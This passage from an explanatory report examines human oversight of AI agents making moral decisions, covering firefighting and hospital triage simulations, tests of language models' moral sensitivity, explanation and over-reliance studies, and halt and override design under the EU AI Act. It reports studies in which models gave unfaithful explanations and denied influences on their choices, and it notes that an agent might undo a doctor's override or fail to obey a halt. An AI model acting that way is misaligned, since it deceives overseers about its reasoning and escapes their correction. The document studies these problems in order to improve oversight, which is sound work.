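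The temperature and the victim's distance from the fire both seem to have changed between the two versions of the rescue decision, so only the imagined alternatives can separate their effects. This may be related to the odd result that the score is lower when the victim is near the fire, even though both the victim and the firefighters who go in are presumably in more danger there.

A straight line also gives strange results far from the situations the raters saw. When the temperature is below the threshold and the victim is far from the fire, the score is negative if the building has more than about 91 minutes left. Treating negative scores as zero fixes the arithmetic, but it implies that deciding whether to send people into a burning building for a critically injured victim has no moral sensitivity at all. That may not be true, even if the guidelines give an obvious answer.

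### What the score leaves out

The rescue equation does not include the number of victims, so one critically injured person and three in the same room get the same score. None of the four equations includes age, although the simulation shows some victims as older men and women. If the agent finds an older victim and a younger one and there is time to rescue only one, many people would see that as a moral decision, but having to choose between them does not raise the score. The same is true if a victim refuses to leave without someone else, or if one of the firefighters is already hurt.

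A low score can therefore mean either that a situation is harmless or that the equation omits its most important feature. The agent cannot tell which, and the person sees the same number in both cases. Adding features would help with the omissions someone can think of, but a fire can always involve an important feature that no one anticipated.

Both agents search the nearest unexplored office first. This rule affects who is found in time, and it could matter a great deal if someone is calling for help from the far end of the building. But search order is not one of the four decisions for which the agents calculate a score, so they never assess whether to hand it over. In Sternberg's terms, they fail at the first step, because they do not recognise an event to react to.

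Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents simplify real firefighting and that the equations apply only to this domain, though they expect the method of eliciting ratings and fitting a model to work in other fields. Their set of features was not arbitrary, because they kept only those that significantly predicted the ratings. But a significance test can only remove features, so any that the experts forgot would still be missing. Anyone can read the equations, however, and see what they leave out. A firefighter who knows that the rescue score ignores the number of victims can watch for that, although doing so takes some of the attention the agent was supposed to save.

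### Can language models notice what nobody listed?

A language model can read a free-text description of a situation, so designers don't have to decide in advance which features count. Findings from 2025 and 2026 differ on how well these models pick out the features that matter.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests make moral issues too easy to notice because the writer of each test case has already selected the morally relevant details and left out the rest. Words such as "steal" or "lie" signal what is wrong, the story usually ends in an explicit dilemma, and readers assume that each detail was included for a reason. An agent that works from bed counts and laboratory results has none of these cues.

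Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six language models to find out how much the highlighting matters. In each experiment, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 cases, and almost 600 other people compared the answers in pairs without being asked to settle the cases themselves. The first experiment used cases from published tests. Four of the six models identified the morally important features better than the public did, and no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills the researchers examined.

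The second experiment used new cases based on everyday stories, with irrelevant details left in and morally loaded words taken out. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the important features, and none did better. All six were about as good as the public at giving reasons for the features they had found and at drawing a conclusion. The models' weakness was therefore in noticing the important features, a task that a joint team design leaves to the agent.

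The gap was modest. The researchers' estimates imply that assessors would prefer the three weaker models' answers to the public's between 41 and 47 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie. The public also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer. But they did this in both experiments, so it cannot explain why the models fell behind only in the second.

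It is less clear what the assessors were rewarding. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public on any skill. Either philosophers have no advantage in these skills, or lay assessors do not recognise it. Unlike the old cases, the new ones lacked highlighting and could not have been in the models' training data, so the effects of these two differences are hard to separate. Twelve cases about relations between individuals are also weak evidence about decisions in hospitals or at fires. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

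Irrelevant material can also change what a model decides. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added short texts or pictures that were emotional but had no moral bearing on the case, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. The shift of more than 30 per cent that Zhu and Lazar cite comes from this study. In one set of cases with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made a small Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. In another set, they made a small Gemma model about 48 points more likely to call other people's behaviour wrong.

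Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and for some it made the effect larger. Most of the models were small, though, and the strongest, GPT-4.1, was less affected. Shaw and colleagues also measured the models' verdicts, not which features they detected. A model could detect that the victim needs help and still choose to walk away, which would be a failure of judgment or motivation in Rest's scheme.

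Shaw and colleagues suggest cutting a model's input down to the core facts before it makes a moral decision. This may make its verdicts more consistent, but someone has to know which facts those are. Identifying them is the task a team would want a morally sensitive agent for, so the suggestion is more useful for the agent's decisions than for its moral supervision.

Some context matters morally, so a change of verdict is not always a mistake. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims the decision-maker's relatives. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage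 points. Models that initially favoured the rule strongly shifted about as much as the others.

In a survey, 132 people also shifted towards breaking the rule. They responded most to family ties (an average shift of about 12 points) and least to the stated benefits (about 8), while most models responded most to the benefits. Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model could agree with people about the original dilemmas and still respond differently to the changes. A hospital could therefore check an agent's choices in routine cases, find them sensible, and still not know how it would react when a patient turns out to be a nurse's child. Whether that relationship should affect the decision is debatable, but staff would probably want to know about it. The study doesn't show whether a model would mention it, because each dilemma stated the important facts and offered two actions.

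### Stable answers and correct answers

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, by several of the researchers behind the 2025 experiments, reports the most optimistic of these results. Its test, MORPH-1K, consists of 1,000 short moral cases from personal, professional and public life. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first in a clean version and then in versions with added noise. The noise was an emotional text from the study by Shaw and colleagues, irrelevant details within the story, or an unrelated earlier conversation with a chatbot.

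The researchers measured how similar each model's two lists were, reasoning that a morally sensitive model should find the same features with and without the noise. They did not judge whether the lists were right. To compare the lists, they used a program that turns text into numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A score of 1 means the program treats two texts as identical in meaning. Each model's lists for the clean and noisy versions had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases, which served as a minimum, had a similarity between 0.57 and 0.69. A much smaller model scored close to the minimum in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least gross failures.

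This result is more optimistic than the earlier ones for several reasons. The models were newer and reasoned at length before answering. The test also examined features rather than verdicts, which may explain why texts that had swayed small models' decisions had so little effect here. Most importantly, it compared each model with itself, whereas the 2025 experiments compared models with people.

The noise was also milder than it sounds, because the language model that added irrelevant sentences to each case was told to leave the existing wording alone. In one case, a woman wants to hire a care agency for her ageing relatives instead of following a family tradition. The noisy version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and a spoon tapping a glass. It keeps the statement that the tradition puts pressure on the same women to do unpaid work, and it still ends by stating the dilemma. The 2025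 experiments had removed morally loaded words, whereas these versions keep the wording that draws attention to the moral issue and add only irrelevant details.

The argument depends on the models doing well on the clean cases. If a model never mentions privacy, for example, it will leave privacy out of both lists, and the lists will match. The paper concedes that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, giving the example of a model that produces the same generic list every time. The minimum score would expose that model, because its lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar. The score would not expose a model that responds to each case but always overlooks the same kind of feature. This failure is more dangerous for a team, because the person would get sensible warnings about everything else and have no reason to suspect a gap.

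The paper relies on earlier studies, including the first of the 2025 experiments, for evidence that models do well on clean cases, but those studies tested other cases and mostly older models. Zhu and Lazar's work is a better check because it includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the eight models. In 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most points that models lacked, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each left out about 1.7 points per dilemma on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro left out about 2.8. They also added many points that the philosophers had not listed, about 7 per dilemma for GPT-5.4 and about 5 for each of the other two. The premise is therefore roughly right for strong models, though they leave things out even without noise. Nobody has shown whether they tend to leave out the same things.

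Two of the eight models tested also helped create the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 drew up themes, and GPT-5.4 wrote all 1,000 cases from them. If these models tend to overlook the same feature, the cases may seldom contain it.

A single omission also has little effect on the similarity score, because the score averages over all the features on a list. Suppose a model lists ten features, each with a similarity of 0.88 to its closest match on the other list. If one of them loses its match and drops to 0.60, the average falls only to 0.85, even if that feature is the reason for calling a doctor.

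All of these tests also indicate to the model that there is something moral to find or decide. An agent at work gets no such hint, and none of the studies counted misses and false alarms in a long series of mostly ordinary decisions. Designers could make up for the missing hint by having a model list the moral features of every decision the agent makes. But in a hospital the list would rarely be empty, so the agent would still need a threshold for calling the doctor. Basing that threshold on the number of features would work poorly, because irrelevant material changed the number in MORPH-1K. A detail such as a ticking clock could then affect whether the agent calls the doctor.

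## Explanation: what the machine must tell the person

Noticing a moral decision helps a team only if the person learns enough to act on it. The person may need to know about the situation, the agent's choice, or how the agent has divided the work. In the 2021 study, van der Waa and colleagues therefore treat explaining a decision, a piece of advice and an allocation as separate tasks. Their 2020 paper concentrated on explaining the moral context.

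In the case of the last hospital bed, the two patients' tied scores explain the allocation, meaning why the case went to the doctor. The moral context is what each choice would mean for the patients, and a doctor who hears only about the tied scores still has to find that out. If the agent then sends another patient to the general ward, the doctor may want to know which symptoms led to that decision.

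These explanations can also be wrong in different ways. A doctor can check whether a description of the moral context fits the patients and the hospital. But an explanation of a decision or an allocation is accurate only if it describes how the agent actually reached it, which the doctor usually can't check.

### Four types of explanation

The rescue decision from the firefighting task illustrates four types of explanation. A critically injured victim lies far from the source of the fire, the temperature is above the safety threshold, and the building will collapse in 40 minutes. The sensitivity score is 4.47, so the more autonomous agent makes the decision itself. Suppose it decides not to send firefighters in.

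| Type | What it gives the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How sure the agent is, ideally with the grounds for it | The agent decided correctly in 17 of 20 similar fires |
| Feature attribution | How much each feature of the situation contributed to the result | The time left adds 0.5 to the sensitivity score, the heat adds 1.0 and the distance adds 0.2 |
| Contrastive | Why the agent did one thing and not another | The agent kept the decision because the score is below 5.0; with less than about 29 minutes left, the person would have received it |
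| Consequence | What each option may lead to | Firefighters might save the victim but might die in the building; if they stay outside they are safe, but the victim may die |

The confidence figure is invented. The contributions in the second row follow from the rescue equation and assumptions about the average fire. Verhagen and colleagues calculated such contributions with SHAP, a common method that divides the difference between the actual score and the average score among the features. For a simple equation with unrelated features, each contribution is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

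The table assumes that the average building has 50 minutes left, half of the buildings are above the temperature threshold, and half of the victims are far from the source. The average score is then about 2.8, and the three contributions bring it to about 4.5. If the average building had 30 minutes left, the same 40 minutes would lower the score by 0.5. Someone who doesn't know the average could take this to mean that a collapse in 40 minutes is nothing to worry about.

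Confidence explanations suit decision support, where the doctor must decide whether to trust advice. The agent can present its record in similar cases, or only the number it got right if time is short. This record is less useful for moral decisions than for diagnoses that later events can confirm, because someone must first judge which of the earlier moral decisions were right.

Feature attributions are quick to read, especially as a chart, so van der Waa and colleagues recommend them for supervised autonomy, where the agent decides too fast for a person to read longer explanations. In decision support, they can reveal a bias, such as a preference for married patients. But they do not show why a feature matters, and different people may interpret the same chart differently.

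Contrastive explanations suit dynamic task allocation because each decision goes to either the agent or the person. Other decisions often lack such an obvious contrast. A doctor who asks why a patient is going to the general ward may be asking why the patient isn't going to intensive care, or why the patient isn't going home. In decision support, the contrast becomes clear once the doctor rejects the advice, and the agent can then point out something the doctor may have overlooked.

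Consequence explanations can be given before or during the work. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed them for control with delayed effects, as when a doctor answers questions about values before a shift. The agent could simulate how it would treat patients given those answers, and the doctor could then correct the answers. This would suit supervised autonomy. Verhagen and colleagues instead had their agents describe the possible results of each option during the work, which suits dynamic task allocation and the 2020 designs in which the agent explains the moral context.

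### The firefighting experiment

Verhagen and colleagues tested explanations based on feature contributions and on consequences with 72 people from their university and personal contacts, nearly all of them under 35. Each person worked with both agents, in separate simulated fires, and received the same type of explanation from both. One group was told only the situation, the options, the sensitivity score and who would decide. A second group also saw a chart of feature contributions. The remaining group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written by hand in advance.

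Each fire lasted up to 15 minutes, representing the 150 minutes before the building collapsed. The team had to rescue victims from 14 offices, and the person could take a decision from the agent or give one back at any time. The researchers paused each fire twice to test what people knew about the situation and the agent. Afterwards, people rated how well certain words described the agent. Words such as "capable" and "reliable" measured trust in its ability, and words such as "ethical" and "sincere" measured moral trust. The researchers measured agreement by survey and by the proportion of the agent's allocations that people left unchanged.

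One agent gave people 70.62 per cent of the decisions and the other gave them 18.58 per cent, yet only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78 per cent) noticed a difference. Of these 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer to be more involved, but only 22 of the 72 participants stated that preference, which is weak support for the conclusion.

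The other measures support it better. People said they agreed more with the less autonomous agent's allocations, and they changed fewer of them. They may have changed fewer partly because an agent that hands over most decisions leaves few to take back. People also had slightly more moral trust in this agent, rating it 5.81 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.44 for the more autonomous one. Trust in the agents' ability did not differ significantly, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on either kind of trust.

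Explaining consequences did change people's behavior. The group given these explanations left fewer allocations unchanged than either of the other groups, mainly because its members took more decisions for themselves. With the more autonomous agent, the difference grew once the sensitivity score passed about 4.1, whereas the other groups took back roughly the same share of decisions at every level of sensitivity. The difference was modest throughout with the less autonomous agent.

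The link with sensitivity is less certain than the overall effect. It comes from a graph in which some points represent as few as 12 decisions, and the researchers did not test the link for significance. The overall association between explanations and interventions was also weak, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

It is also unclear whether the extra interventions improved anything. Most people rescued every victim whichever explanation they received, so outcomes had little room to improve. One participant took a decision back because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". This could reflect greater moral awareness, or it could just be a reaction to reading about possible deaths. Across all groups, people took back only about 27 per cent of the decisions that the more autonomous agent kept with a score of 4.2 or higher, the level at which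 the researchers thought a person should decide.

### How the experiment measured human control

Verhagen and colleagues also gave each person a score for meaningful human control over each agent. They measured five components, converted them to the same scale, and used the lowest as the score.

| Component | How the researchers measured it | Share of scores it determined |
|---|---|---|
| Exertion of control | Survey about keeping an overview, time pressure and comfort with decisions | 19% |
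| Involvement | Quiz about the situation | 19% |
| Understanding of the agent | Quiz about what the agent had done and would do | 39% |
| Interaction | Log of whether people intervened when they should | 10% |
| Understanding of responsibility | Survey about who was responsible for bad outcomes | 12% |

Taking the lowest component as the score makes sense if control fails whenever any part of it fails. A person who understands everything but never intervenes is not in control. The drawback is that improving one component does not change the score if another is lower.

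Explaining consequences had no significant effect on the score, but this is only weak evidence that such explanations do nothing for control. The quiz about the agent was the component that most often determined the score, and it included questions such as which victim the agent had found in a particular office. Explanations could make people more aware of what was at stake without helping them remember such details.

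Explaining consequences also seems to have changed which component was weakest. Interaction determined 4 per cent of the scores in that group, compared with 10 per cent in the group shown feature contributions and 16 per cent in the group given no additional information. The survey about overview and time pressure determined 24 per cent, compared with 17 and 16 per cent in the other two groups. People who took more decisions back may have found the task harder to manage.

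The score was significantly higher with the less autonomous agent, at 50.58 per cent against 46.90 per cent, but the interaction component counts different errors for the two agents. It counts an error when the more autonomous agent keeps a decision with a score of 4.2 or higher and the person does not take it back. The less autonomous agent has already handed over all such decisions, so this error cannot occur with it. Someone who never intervenes therefore gets a perfect interaction score with the less autonomous agent and a lower score with the more autonomous one.

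This is partly justified, because by the researchers' own standard the more autonomous agent keeps decisions it should hand over. But by that standard the less autonomous agent also hands over decisions it should keep, those between 3.5 and 4.2. People lose nothing by accepting these decisions, and the measure even counts giving them back to the agent as an error.

Interaction determined 18.92 per cent of the scores with the more autonomous agent and 1.37 per cent with the other, or about 14 people and one person respectively. Removing this component would close the gap between the agents only if those 14 scores rose by about 19 points each. That is a large rise, so the component probably explains only part of the gap. A smaller rise might still have made the difference statistically insignificant.

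### Explanation and over-reliance

The main argument for explanation is that people need it to exercise control. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that people cannot step in accurately and in time if they don't know what an agent observes or how it uses those observations. Verhagen and colleagues add that responsibility requires awareness of the likely consequences, which an explanation can provide.

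The argument about control assumes that people read explanations and that explanations help them tell good decisions from bad ones. Health workers under time pressure in the simulated hospital rarely read them, and experiments with AI advice cast doubt on the second assumption. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from a system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations made people more accurate, but only because they followed the advice more often, which raises accuracy when the advice is usually right. People did not get better at rejecting wrong advice.

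Some participants also saw the separate assessments the system had made from the photographs and from the technical details. They followed the advice more when these assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that the advice was no more likely to be correct when they did. An agent that shows a doctor several reasons for the same decision could be persuasive in the same way.

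Doctors can be misled too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

The danger appeared in cases where the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors who found no support for the model's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support the model, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so those who were already wavering may have judged them generously. No group saw the model's answers without sources, so the study cannot show that the sources caused the mistakes.

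Explanations may also fail to expose bias, even though exposing it is one of the main reasons for providing them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of earlier research, cites a more favourable study, in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But this combined measure can improve just because people accept more correct recommendations, and the review also lists the study among three that it links to over-reliance or similar biases.

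Experience may give people some protection against incorrect AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which experienced doctors resisted such advice better than lay people did. The firefighting experiment did not recruit professional firefighters, who might also have used the explanations differently.

### Steering a moral choice

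In a moral decision, an explanation can also change what the person thinks is right. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, presented people in Russia with 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Before answering, two groups heard an "AI", which was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. One group heard only its choices, and the other also heard one or two sentences of moral justification for each. A third group instead heard six actors, posing as participants, all give the same answer. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against the choices people normally made.

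The AI's answers influenced people much more when they came with a justification. The difference was 0.80 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large, and the justified answers influenced people about as much as the unanimous group of actors did. People who answered alongside the actors wrote something different on a private form from what they had said aloud in 56 per cent of their answers. With the justified AI answers this happened in under 3 per cent, so those people seem to have accepted the answers and not just gone along with them. One admitted that the AI had given "something of a hint" but still felt that the decision was entirely their own.

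An explanation should let people change their minds for good reasons. But people might have accepted an equally short justification for the opposite answer, and the experiment did not test this. It is also unclear what kind of reason persuaded them. The paper describes the scripted answers as based on moral rules, yet one of its sample justifications favours an option because it saves more lives.

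The agents in the firefighting experiment listed good and bad consequences of both options, which is less likely to push people towards one of them. But a list can still steer people, as the surgical robot's explanation could, if it includes the possibility that firefighters will die but not how likely this is. The researchers wrote the lists for a simulation they had designed, whereas an agent in a real fire would have to predict the consequences.

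### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the agent reached its decision. This is easy to achieve for the firefighting agents' allocations, which depend on a short equation and a threshold, but much harder for language models. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains an answer it has already given in a separate computation. That computation may not use the information that led to the answer, and may only produce a plausible story that fits it.

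Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by whether they helped an observer predict what the model would do next. The model answered a question and explained its answer. An observer then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *B* the accuracy with it, the gain is

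(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

For example, if the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, it removes a fifth of the observer's errors, so the gain is 20 per cent. The observers were other language models, so the gain for people might be larger or smaller.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11 and 37 per cent. They also helped slightly more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that models have some information about their own workings. But the average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, at 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for diagnosing diabetes.

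About 5 to 15 per cent of each model's explanations misled every observer into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A supervisor who read only the first explanation would have concluded that the model avoids active intervention, and would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

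Models can also deny an influence when asked about it directly. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, had models choose which of two groups to save from death. Short additions to the question, such as a user's preference for one group, shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, sometimes away from the group the addition favoured. When asked about such cases in this test and another, the models identified the addition but denied that it had affected them 78 per cent of the time.

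Some of these denials may have been true, because the shift shows up only over many trials and a model might have made a particular choice anyway. GPT-5.2 usually denied the influence, while DeepSeek admitted it in 92 per cent of its few cases in the task about saving lives.

Contrastive explanations can also fail more simply, by getting the facts wrong. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small language models to choose between short profiles of films or people and to say what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32 per cent of the specific answers, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Rastogi also tried adding facts that really were missing. In one set of models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but there was no significant effect in a second set.

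Larger models may explain their answers more faithfully. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to suggest an edit to the input that would change their own answer. The suggested edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a bigger model gives more faithful explanations.

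One way to test an agent's explanation before putting it to work is to change one fact about a patient, such as gender, and check whether the agent still acts on the reason it gave. During a shift, the doctor sees only one version of each patient, so has no second answer to compare with the explanation.

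## Halting, resuming and overriding

A person who understands and disagrees with what an agent is about to do must still be able to change it. There are several ways to do this, and they affect the people concerned differently.

Suppose the hospital agent is about to give the last intensive-care bed to patient A, whose priority score is slightly higher than patient B's. The agent has not called the doctor because the scores aren't tied, but the doctor happens to be watching and has doubts.

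| Intervention | What the doctor does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops the agent's work in a state from which it can continue | Nobody gets the bed yet, and the agent assigns no other patients either |
| Resume | Lets the agent continue | A gets the bed, unless something has changed |
| Veto | Forbids this assignment without choosing another | The agent has to find another use for the bed |
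| Override | Replaces the agent's decision | B gets the bed |
| Reallocation | Takes the decision over from the agent | The doctor decides, and may still choose A |

An override only makes sense if the doctor already knows the answer. A doctor who is unsure is better off reallocating the decision, because the agent can keep assigning other patients in the meantime. The effect of a veto depends on how many options are left. If only patients A and B need the bed, vetoing A amounts to choosing B. If patient C needs it too, the agent will choose between B and C using the same score that the doctor distrusted.

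The timing of an override also matters. Before A reaches the ward, an override only changes a plan. Once A is in the bed, giving the bed to B means taking A off intensive care, which is a new moral decision and one that many doctors would find harder to justify than never admitting A.

Designers must also decide what happens if the doctor does nothing. An agent that needs permission will leave the bed empty until the doctor answers, while one that acts unless someone vetoes will give the bed to A. An attentive doctor can get the same result with either agent, but if the doctor is busy with another patient, the result depends on which design was chosen.

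### What an agent needs in order to stop and start again

The unaided and explained designs of 2020 both require an agent that can halt and resume its work at any time. This requirement is demanding, though Van der Waa and colleagues state it in a single line.

To halt, the agent needs a safe state, in which its work can pause for a while without making anyone worse off. A surgical robot that has just opened a blood vessel is not in a safe state. It can accept an order to halt at any time, but it has to close the vessel before it stops. The surgeon therefore needs to know how long the robot will take to reach a safe state and what it will do before then, since it could make the movement the surgeon wanted to prevent.

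The agent also needs a record of its progress, including anything it has started but not finished. If the hospital agent has reserved the bed for A but not yet told the ward, a doctor may see it empty and give it to someone else. Van der Waa and colleagues say a handover should cover task progress, current threats and opportunities, and the relevant context, and the agent should also report what information it lacks. The person needs the same information after a halt, because they may decide to do the work instead of letting the agent resume.

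Before resuming, the agent has to check whether the situation has changed. B may have got worse, or another bed may have come free. The doctor may also have changed something, and the agent must treat that change as settled. If the agent only repeats its calculation, A will still have the higher score, and the agent may try to undo the doctor's override. The override doesn't change the scoring rule, so the agent will rank the next two patients like A and B the same way unless someone changes the rule.

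Stopping is easier at points chosen in advance. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe software built around language-model agents, in which work pauses at checkpoints until a person gives permission or clarifies something. Designers can put a checkpoint where the work is already in a safe state, but it only helps with moral decisions that somebody foresaw. All of this assumes that the agent obeys a halt, which cannot be taken for granted.

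### When halting does harm

When a person is unsure, halting is the cautious choice as long as nothing gets worse in the meantime, but moral decisions often arise in situations that get worse during a halt.

In the brain operation from the 2020 paper, continuing and aborting both carry grave risks. A short halt may give the surgeon time to think with little added risk, but a long enough halt aborts the surgery without anyone having chosen that outcome. If the patient is bleeding, even a short halt may be too long.

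A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving and a hovering one drains its battery, so the safe state after a halt may be a holding pattern or a return to base. Van der Waa and colleagues divide a surveillance drone's work into searching for a person, profiling them by their appearance and movements, and warning them, possibly with force. If an operator halts the drone during profiling and it hovers overhead with its camera running, it still intrudes on that person's privacy. If it turns away, it may lose sight of someone who is about to attack. The case for halting is much clearer just before a forceful warning, because force used on an innocent person can't be undone.

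Patients who deteriorate while waiting are the strongest counterexample to the idea that halting is cautious. Suppose one new patient arrives every minute and the doctor needs six minutes to choose between A and B. If the doctor halts the agent, six more patients will be waiting for care by the time the doctor decides. If the doctor takes over only this decision and the agent continues with the others, only A and B have to wait. Even that wait may kill A, if A would have survived with immediate treatment.

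*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the task features that should determine how much freedom an agent gets. Deleting a database or sending an email can't be undone, so these actions call for stricter limits than drafting an email. The same test applies to a halt. Halting a drafting agent does no lasting harm, but halting an agent during triage can do harm as irreversible as that of a wrong assignment. Designers can work out in advance which decisions can wait and what the agent should do if nobody answers.

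### Which team designs allow intervention

Of the 2020 designs, the unaided and explained ones let the person halt the agent and take over, but the joint and autonomous ones do not. The joint design can even reverse the roles, because the agent can veto the surgeon's choices by ruling out some options.

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the joint and autonomous designs still allow meaningful human control, but only indirectly. For the autonomous design, this must mean control exercised in advance. Tomašev and colleagues are wary of full autonomy. They write that people would have to trust a fully autonomous agent with moral decisions and may never choose to permit this, because present agents are "severely lacking" in the capacity to make such decisions.

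Of the designs from 2021, dynamic task allocation lets the person reallocate any decision, while supervised autonomy relies on the values people state before the work starts. In decision support, the person overrides the agent by choosing something other than what it advises. No other design makes overriding easier, so experiments with advice are a good test of whether people override well.

### Arkin's ethical governor

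In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, a last check between the robot's decision to fire and the weapon. The governor compared each proposed attack with rules drawn from the laws of war and the military's rules of engagement. It blocked any attack that a rule prohibited or that no rule required.

A human operator could override this verdict in either direction, by holding fire when the governor allowed an attack or by ordering an attack that it had blocked. Ordering a blocked attack was harder, because the operator first had to be told which rules the attack would break and then had to accept responsibility explicitly.

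For weapons this seems right, because nobody can reverse a mistaken killing, while an operator who wrongly holds fire will often get another chance. The extra steps also give an angry or frightened operator a moment to reconsider. But holding fire can also lead to deaths, for instance when the target is about to kill civilians, and then the operator doesn't have time for the extra steps. The arrangement also relies on the governor applying its prohibitions correctly. If it misclassifies an armoured vehicle as an ambulance, the operator has to go through the extra steps to override it.

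The principle is hard to apply to the hospital, where neither option is more restrained, because taking the bed from A gives it to B. Making one override harder than the other would just favour one patient, so overriding towards either should be equally easy. The case for extra steps is stronger once the agent's decision has taken effect and A is in the bed. Moving A out should then take more than one click, whoever gets the bed next.

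### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article does not mention resuming, so a system could comply without having a reliable way to restart after a halt.

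The article contains an asymmetry similar to Arkin's. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, but one person can decide to ignore it. There are exceptions to the two-person requirement for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The EU delayed the requirements partly so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. The Slovenian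 regulator AKOS confirms that the earlier date covers the uses listed in Annex III of the act. These include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so the hospital agent would probably have to comply from December 2027.

Once the rules apply, it may be hard to tell whether an overseer has followed them well. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. A hiring system's builder and the employer using it may disagree about what is fair, and it is unclear whether the builder's view binds the employer's overseer. An overseer who lets a questionable decision stand may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, or may have a different idea of fairness.

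Operators must also be able to use this legal power at work. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says people commonly assume that operators overseeing a system have the authority to decide and suitable mechanisms for overriding it. A nurse whose screen has an override button may still need a consultant's approval to press it.

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. In the US, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

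This requirement doesn't give a person a veto over each attack. The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, usually after senior officials have reviewed the weapons. It puts weapons whose operators can end an attack in a separate category. The policy is therefore a form of prior control, because human judgment before the launch can satisfy the requirement.

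### Whether people override the right decisions

The power to override improves decisions only if people reject the bad ones and leave the good ones alone. A person who rejected every decision would catch all the mistakes but also throw out all the good decisions.

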